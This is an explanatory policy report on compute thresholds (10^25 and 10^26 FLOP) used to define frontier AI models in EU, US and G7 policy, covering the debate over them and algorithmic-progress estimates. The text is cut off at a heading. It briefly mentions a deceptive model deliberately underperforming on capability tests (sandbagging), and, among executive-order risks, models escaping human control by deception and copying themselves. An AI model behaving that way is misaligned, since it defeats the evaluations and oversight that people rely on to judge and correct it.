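# How governments define frontier AI models: compute thresholds in US and G7 policy, and the AI Safety Summits

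## What does it mean to define a frontier AI model by its training compute?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Since 2023, governments have tried to write rules for these models alone, reasoning that the most advanced systems may have dangerous abilities that nobody can predict. The United States and the European Union defined the models mainly by a number, the amount of computation used to train them. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of wealthy democracies, described them in words, as did a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park in England.

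### Training, parameters and FLOP

A frontier AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets these numbers. For a language model, the training data is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in a stage called pre-training. In a shorter stage that follows, called post-training, they tune the model to follow instructions and improve particular skills such as coding (Meta's Llama Team, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

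Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication.

The abbreviation causes some confusion, because chip makers give the speed of their products in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article from the Institute for Law and AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy FLOP per second is the speedometer. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked case: an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, gets through about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week. A slower chip reaches the same total if it runs for longer. The thresholds for models concern the total. (The American executive order of 2023 also had a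 reporting rule for large computing clusters, and that one did use operations per second.)

### The estimate C = 6 × N × D

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For most large language models a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The 6 in the formula is the number of operations per parameter needed to process one token during training. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, derives it for a layer with n parameters. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the layer multiplies its input by each parameter and adds up the results. That takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2n operations. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes two calculations of the same size, or 4n operations. The first finds how the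 error depends on the layer's input, so that the correction can be passed back to earlier layers. The second finds how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, so that the training program can adjust them. The two passes total 6n operations per token, so a layer with one million parameters requires six million. Adding up all the layers and tokens gives the formula.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published both inputs, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens.

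6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The formula leaves out some computation, chiefly that of relating each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) included this computation for Llama in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's research centre, and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They also warn that some models use only part of their parameters for each token. For those models, N should count only the active parameters.

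A second way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. Erben and colleagues put that share at 20% to 60% in practice. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of peak, a cluster of that size would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A single A100 running at peak speed would need nearly 4,000 years.

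Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, partly because a developer can use it without revealing its model's design or the size of its dataset. In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) accepts any method whose result the provider judges accurate to within 30%. Both methods can also be used to forecast training compute, since a developer plans its chips, parameters and tokens before training starts. This is a large attraction for legislators because it allows a duty to begin before the model exists.

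The threshold in EU law is 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the American threshold at 10^26 FLOP in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one, so the model was above the first and below the second by more than any plausible error in the estimate.

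When a model's training compute is close to a threshold, whether it crosses can depend on which stages of training count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because later tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they know of) and developers repeat it so often that constant re-measurement would be impractical. The EU instead counts the compute used in all activities meant to improve the model before its release.

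### What a legal definition is for

The definition determines who must meet the law's other requirements, such as notifying a government, testing the model or reporting accidents. It does not establish that the model is dangerous. The EU classifies a model above 10^25 FLOP as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", but this is a legal presumption that the provider can contest. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the threshold as a filter and a trigger for closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention, and that the tests that follow should determine what precautions it needs. How well compute works as a filter is disputed.

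A definition used to filter models has to be clear. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Institute for Law and AI points out that when a definition is uncertain, cautious companies spend money complying with rules that don't apply to them, others break rules they didn't know applied, and the public pays for the litigation. The institute identifies five kinds of elements that a definition can use.

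| Element | Example | Main legal advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical inputs | More than 10^26 operations in training | Objective, and a developer can estimate it before training | A proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk; better training methods weaken the link |
| Capabilities | Benchmark results as good as those of a 10^26-FLOP model from 2024 | Keeps its meaning when training becomes more efficient | Hard to measure accurately, and generally only after training |
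| Risk | Makes it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons | Can leave out models that are capable but harmless | Harder still to measure than capability |
| Epistemic elements | A model whose abilities regulators do not yet understand well | The scope shifts by itself as regulators learn | Someone has to decide which models count as unfamiliar |
| Deployment context | The number of registered users | Indicates what kind of harm is likely and how far it could spread | Carries too little information to stand alone |

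The epistemic element, the least familiar of these, concerns what is generally known about a model, not what its developer knew or whether the developer was negligent. The institute's precedent is the American Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that manufacturers have made in the country. Any substance missing from the list is "new" and faces extra control. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would no longer count as a frontier model once regulators understood it well enough.

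Most definitions in use combine criteria, and joining them with "or" covers more models than joining them with "and". California's 2024 bill SB 1047 switched from "or" to "and". The May draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* likely to perform as well as such a model would have in 2024, so that small, efficient models would not escape coverage. The final text, which the governor vetoed, required more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million. The cost requirement would have kept the bill from covering cheap models as computing prices fell.

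A rule that applies during training is also hard to base on capabilities, because nobody can measure most of them until training is over. This is probably a large part of why legislators who wanted early notice began with compute, whether or not they thought it was a good measure of danger.

### Fixing the number in statute or leaving it to a regulator

A legislature can write the compute threshold into a statute, or it can describe the category in general terms and let an agency set the number. A statute is slow and politically difficult to pass, and just as slow to amend, but it has more democratic legitimacy and is not open to several legal challenges that can overturn an agency's rule. An agency has more technical expertise and can revise its definition sooner, but it can only act within the authority the legislature has given it.

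*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the usual American rulemaking procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and publishes the final rule, then normally waits another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. The process takes from several months to several years, although an agency can skip steps for good cause.

American agencies have also lost some of their freedom to interpret statutes. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined "small electric motor", a phrase in an energy statute, as a motor of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was not small. The court deferred to the department because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. In 2024 the Supreme Court abolished that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises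 v. Raimondo*, so a judge would now decide which reading fits the statute better. If Congress wrote "frontier model" into a law without expressly telling an agency to define it, the same kind of dispute could arise over a compute threshold. Congress has not yet passed such a law. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress, all still pending.

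Governments often set a compute threshold and let an agency or other executive body change it. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations but authorises the Commission to amend it. Executive Order 14110 described the models it covered in broad terms, told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions, and used a threshold of 10^26 until then. Because an executive order needs no vote in Congress, it can be issued and revoked quickly, and President Trump revoked this one when he took office.

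### The G7, and a timeline

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. The G7 has no parliament or court. Its leaders and ministers issue joint statements, which bind a developer only if a member writes them into its own law. The presidency rotates each year. Japan held it in 2023 and hosted the leaders in Hiroshima, so the G7's work on advanced AI is called the Hiroshima process.

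- May 2023: G7 leaders started the Hiroshima process.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, with its threshold of 10^26 operations.
- 30 October 2023: The G7 published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: South Korea and the United Kingdom held the second summit, in Seoul.
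- July 2024: The EU published the AI Act, which takes full effect in 2028 according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).
- September 2024: California's governor vetoed SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: France hosted the third summit, in Paris.
- 18 July 2025: The Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).
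- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply.
- January 2026: California's frontier AI law took effect; New York's follows in January 2027, as Tam notes in *United States*.
- February 2026: India hosted the fourth summit, in New Delhi.
- June 2026: A new US executive order defined "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities.
- June 2026: G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, according to iTnews, in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.
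- 27 July 2026: Amendments to the AI Act entered into force, as Legal 500 reports in *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).
- 2 August 2026: The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.
- September 2026: Six American technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 20 October 2026: G7 digital ministers agreed to consider common methods of assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press, in *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*.
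- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both houses of Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

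## How well does training compute indicate what a model can do and how dangerous it is?

Legislators care about training compute only as a sign of danger, and the connection is indirect. A model trained with more compute usually has a lower loss, which is its average error in predicting text, and models with lower loss usually do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can cause more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails in an important job. Heim and Koessler point out that none of these correlations is perfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They still defend compute thresholds because they think a crude measure is good enough for a limited task.

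### The case for compute

The link between compute and loss is the best established. As compute grows, loss falls along a fairly regular curve, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. The link between loss and capability is rougher. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, although some of these reversals disappeared when models grew larger still. Other abilities seemed to appear suddenly, partly because of how they were scored. For example, a mathematics test that gives credit only for the exact answer shows no progress while a model's attempts are getting closer. The link between capability and harm depends heavily on circumstances outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack.

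Compute also has practical advantages that better indicators of risk lack. A developer can calculate it at little expense before training starts, so a regulator can require strong security during training, when a thief could already steal the model. Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or model design.

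Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark while keeping the ability that the benchmark was meant to measure. But if it cuts training compute and changes nothing else, it gets a worse model.

A threshold also spares small developers, because compute costs money. Heim and Koessler put the computing bill at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These figures assume a low rental price for chips and leave out salaries and experiments. The protection weakens over time, since the compute a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

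Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. In their view, a developer whose model crosses a compute threshold should therefore have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and further safeguards should depend on the results. A regulator may require some precautions from the start, but the developer should be able to drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary.

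Their precedent is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. They also think most AI rules should ignore compute. Discrimination in hiring, for example, depends on how an employer uses a model, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

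A regulator could base a threshold on what a model can do, or on how much harm it is likely to cause, instead of on compute. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that these kinds of threshold serve different purposes and cannot replace one another.

| Threshold | Example | What it should decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^25 operations in training | Whether a model needs closer examination | Only loosely related to risk |
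| Capability | The model can give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Whether the developer must add safeguards before it goes ahead | Leaves out who would misuse the model and how prepared society is |
| Risk | The model may raise the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage by no more than a set number of percentage points | Where to put the capability thresholds | Nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably |

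Risk thresholds are the most principled, and other industries use them directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers have little comparable history for estimating such a probability. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a capability could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk exceeds the acceptable limit.

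Researchers found that companies in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a disaster and paid less attention to how likely the disaster was. This can make a capability threshold too strict. Risk thresholds, however, give a company a reason to produce low risk estimates.

Heim and Koessler argue that capability tests cannot be used for the initial sorting of models because they come too late for rules that apply during training and are unreliable. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Developers can pick the tests that suit them, and a deceptive model might underperform on purpose (known as sandbagging).

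Heim and Koessler rate the correlation of compute with risk as "medium" and that of capability tests as "medium to high", but they rate compute "high" for difficulty of circumvention and capability tests only "low to medium". By these ratings, a regulator that replaced compute with capability tests would have a slightly better indicator of risk, but one that is much easier to circumvent. The ratings are the two researchers' initial judgements, not measurements.

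### Hooker's objections and the replies

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. At the time, she headed the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models and so has an interest in where regulators set the thresholds. Cohere turned her argument into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

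Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These comparisons are based on parameter counts, but the thresholds are set in training compute, which is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as a 180-billion-parameter model trained on about 670 billion tokens. Some of the improvement on the leaderboard may come from training small models for longer, and a compute threshold would take that extra training into account.

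Better methods must account for some of the rest, and Hooker lists many, from removing duplicates in training data to tuning models on instructions. Heim and Koessler accept that such methods weaken a threshold over time, but argue that this progress is gradual and happens across the field, and that an individual developer cannot use it to escape regulation at will.

Another reply is that thresholds are meant for the most advanced models, where dangerous abilities would probably appear first. Transformer's article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

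Hooker also denies that anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at a given amount of compute. She argues that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss, and that researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Some abilities, such as code generation, have scaled predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but others scale erratically. She adds that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26.

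Heim and Koessler concede that nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do, but they see this as a good reason for regulators to examine models larger than any before them. In 2024, probably no existing model exceeded 10^26 operations, and only the leading ones exceeded 10^25. This seems a fair defence of a threshold near the frontier, but it is a weaker defence of any particular number because the frontier moves. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

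Some of Hooker's objections apply only if compute is the sole criterion. A threshold would treat two models trained with the same compute alike, even if only one had safety training. Models may also be more dangerous when combined or given tools than they are on their own. If crossing the threshold only triggers an examination, the examiners can consider safety training, tools and combined models. Her complaint that governments had not said how to count the operations was justified in 2024, but the European Commission's guidelines have since partly addressed it.

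Hooker and her opponents have largely similar doubts about using compute thresholds for specialised models. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A model called xTrimoPGLM used about six times that much compute, but in Hooker's view it did not present a clearly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general models and that data quality matters much more for them. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools.

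Hooker would keep compute as one measure in a broader index of risk, and Heim and Koessler would add other measures as the link between compute and risk weakens. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether compute is still good enough to use first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned from academic experts, gives qualified support to the defenders of compute. It describes thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and recommends that governments be able to change both the measure and the cutoff value.

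### How fast the required compute falls

Better data, model designs or training procedures let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If these improvements come quickly, a new model well below a compute threshold may soon match an earlier one above it. Estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds each year, the lowest of the three best-known figures. Their data cover only pre-training, from 2012 to 2023.

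Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about a sixth each year. They began by putting 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare models that never took the same test. They then assumed that a model's score S on this scale rises with the logarithm of its training compute C:

S = k × ln C + b

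Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimates of k come from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. They average 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

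By the same numbers, a tenfold increase in compute with unchanged methods adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so ten times more compute, which is the gap between the EU and American thresholds, would cover a little over a third of the distance between them. Better methods would add as much in about 16 months, but the rate at which methods improve is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama generation they used, Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction each year in the compute needed to reach a given score.

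The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The post estimates how much less compute later developers need each year to reproduce an existing capability. For each level of capability, it tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least compute so far, and fits a line through them. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction a year, and a subjectively weighted average gives about 60-fold. Unlike the figure of 3, these include post-training.

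Some estimates are lower. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

If a capability needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 and the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, it would need 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, in 2026. The other rates give very different results.

| Yearly reduction | Source | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
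|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast because a single A100 chip running at its peak speed could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about two and a half weeks. MIRI itself expected a lower figure for the following year, about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

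Anson Ho, who co-authored both the 3-fold and the 6-fold estimates, reviewed the field in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models. His best guess was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and he called the evidence "pretty shoddy". The 2024 paper had assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false, and a critic had calculated that correcting this might make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Developers may also train models to do well on benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to real work, which would make progress look faster than it is.

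The compute saved by better methods may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the past gains to a few changes that help large models much more than small ones. The total saving was about 3,360-fold at the largest scales, but may have been only 20-fold over ten years at 10^16 FLOP. If this is right, small developers benefit less from new methods than the headline figures suggest. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result for the largest models is extrapolated over five orders of magnitude.

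Even at the middle estimates, a fixed threshold may keep catching the newest and largest models, because their compute has been growing, while gradually missing models that can do what the largest ones did a year or two earlier. The threshold can still serve a regulator that wants early warning of a new danger, but a regulator that wants to control everyone who has a dangerous capability can rely on it only until others can reach that capability with less compute than the threshold. At the 6-fold rate, a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP would require only 10^25 after about 15 months.

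Researchers sometimes account for better training methods by using effective compute, the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now. Someone would have to choose which performance to measure, and an outsider would need confidential details of the developer's methods to check the result.

### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

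Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Shortly afterwards, developers began to release reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This is part of post-training, so a count limited to pre-training would leave it out.

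Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics benchmarks as would be expected of non-reasoning models trained with roughly ten times more compute. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024, from about 0.35 to 0.69 points a year on their scale. Every model that set a new record after October of that year was a reasoning model. Their method for detecting an acceleration is unreliable on its own, since it gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations, but they note signs of a similar acceleration in separate research on the length of tasks that models can complete.

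Training thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses after training, each time it answers, and reasoning models use far more of it. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, so Llama 3.1 405B performs about 8 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens. For a difficult problem, a user could have it write 100 such answers and keep the best, which is called best-of-n sampling. That would take 8 × 10^17 operations, and the user could do it more than 40 million times before using as much compute as the model's training did.

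Hooker made this objection in 2024, citing an estimate that improvements of this kind matched the gains from using 5 to 20 times more training compute. She added that a user can supply dangerous knowledge that a model did not learn in training by giving it whole books with a question or connecting it to a search engine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the concern and describes a loophole that other researchers had identified, in which a developer trains a model with less compute and makes up the difference by using more when the model runs.

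Heim and Koessler answered that a regulator could set the threshold about ten times lower to leave a margin for later improvements. They also expected that such improvements would not let a model overtake others trained with vastly more compute, partly because some techniques work better on larger models. The estimate for early reasoning models fits this expectation, but a tenfold gain would use up the whole margin.

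Run-time compute also complicates the safety tests that follow when a model crosses a threshold. A model's ability is no longer entirely fixed when training ends, because it depends on how much compute a user applies to an answer. A test that gives the model little run-time compute may understate what a determined and well-funded user could get from it.

### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by distilling somebody else's model, which means training a smaller model (the student) to imitate the answers or other outputs of the larger one (the teacher). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

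Distillation appears to need less compute partly because people usually count only the compute used to train the student model, not the compute used to train the teacher model it learns from. A threshold applied this way could miss a student whose teacher was well above the threshold. Including the compute used to produce the training data would help, but a developer that distils another company's model may not know how much compute that company used.

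Epoch AI notes that distillation alone does not let a developer surpass the capabilities of existing models. If regulators examined the teacher model, they should therefore have a fair idea of what the student model might be able to do, but they would not know how the student's developer protects it or who can use it.

### Testing the link on recent models

Frontier models with similar capabilities can differ widely in training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 were released about a month apart in 2025, and according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scored slightly higher, 2.65 against 2.51. Ho doubts that the gap in compute reflects progress in methods, since a fivefold saving every month would cut the compute needed by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

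The cause of the gap hardly matters for a threshold. Two leading developers needed very different amounts of compute for similar results, so it is no longer strictly true that the best models are always those trained with the most compute. A threshold can still work as a filter if both models are above it, because it does not have to rank them. But a fivefold difference is enough to put two equally capable models on opposite sides of a threshold.

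Epoch AI also observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes fivefold yearly growth in training compute over a longer period, so both can be true. But if developers continue to improve models mainly through better data and post-training, a compute threshold will reflect less of what makes new models capable.

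Nearly all these numbers measure general ability rather than danger. Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A higher score on their scale does not show that a model could help someone break into a power grid or make a pathogen. Hooker cites research finding that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and that they memorise more rare pieces of their training data, which can expose private information. But these effects appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so they do not justify setting a threshold at that level.

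Outsiders often cannot check whether a model is above a compute threshold. Epoch AI says that a model's training compute is frequently unknown and that developers publish very little about post-training. MIRI relied on Epoch AI's compute estimates to calculate the rate of progress, so an error in those estimates would also affect the calculated rate. Heim and Koessler call compute externally verifiable by parties such as cloud companies, which hold records of chip use. A regulator with the legal power to demand such records can verify a developer's figure. Independent researchers and journalists usually have to trust the developer or make their own estimate, and an estimate that is off by a factor of two or three can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

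## How has the US federal government defined frontier models since 2023?

Congress has not defined a frontier model in any law, so federal definitions have all come from the president and the agencies under him. The Biden administration used a public compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The Trump administration dropped that threshold. More than a year later, it ordered a secret test of how well a model can hack computers. It also restricted two models by name and reached an agreement with six companies that applies only to them.

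| Measure | What it covers | What follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the Commerce Department | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Export rule on model weights, January 2025 | Unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A licence to send the weights abroad | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
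| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Voluntary early access for the government | In force |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Two named models | No access for foreign nationals | Ended on 30 June 2026 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed it | Voluntary controls and audits | The companies have set dates for the first steps |

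### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its text, in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" by five features:

- The developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from raw data, for example by predicting the next word, without people labelling the examples.
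- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of dangerous tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets; and escaping human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing these abilities.

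A company could easily check the number of parameters, but whether its model posed a serious risk was a matter of judgement and hard to settle before the model existed. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the secretary did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, meant that a developer could not get below the threshold by switching number formats.

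The definition in words covered far smaller models than the number did. Suppose a developer trained a model with 20 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1:

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 operations

This is about a fiftieth of the threshold of 10^26 operations. A model trained on the same data would need more than a trillion parameters to reach it. In practice, the threshold determined which companies had to report.

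The interim threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. These models fit the order's definition poorly because their training data and uses are narrow, but the interim threshold applied to "any model" that exceeded it.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report too. The order defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster would need roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to reach it. Running at 40% of its peak, it could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for models, in about 29 days. The cluster Meta used for Llama 3.1 was about a sixth of that size and would have needed nearly six months. A company could therefore cross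 the threshold for models using a cluster below the threshold for hardware.

The duty to report on a cluster applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one, including individuals, and covered its location and total computing power. The duty to report on a model applied to companies that were developing one or had shown an intent to. They had to keep the government informed of three things:

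- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done about them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any tests it had done on whether its model could help people obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

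The order based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model. A planned rule based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers training large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The interim test for that rule was narrower, covering only models that both needed more than 10^26 operations to train and were trained on a cluster above the hardware threshold.

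Sara Hooker has complained that the threshold was not justified, and the section of the order that set it at 10^26 operations gave no reason for it. Training any model that existed at the time had probably taken less compute than that, so the government may have wanted early warning of the next generation, but this is an inference from the threshold's effect.

### The reporting proposal and the export rule

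In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule. It would have required a company to notify the bureau every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The proposal kept the threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second but raised the networking condition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau had not finalized the rule when the administration changed.

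In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the same bureau used the 10^26 threshold again in a rule on the export of advanced chips, known as the AI diffusion rule. The rule also placed the weights of the largest models under export control for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of such a model to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in close allies. Previously, the threshold had triggered a reporting requirement. Heim and Koessler's reasoning implies that a licence requirement is a heavy obligation to base on such a crude measure.

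President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as he had promised during his campaign. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order. The export rule was based on export control law rather than that order, so revoking it required a separate decision. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department objected to the burden on companies and to the way the rule ranked other countries, but these objections indicate little about its view of 10^26 as a measure.

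### The order of June 2026

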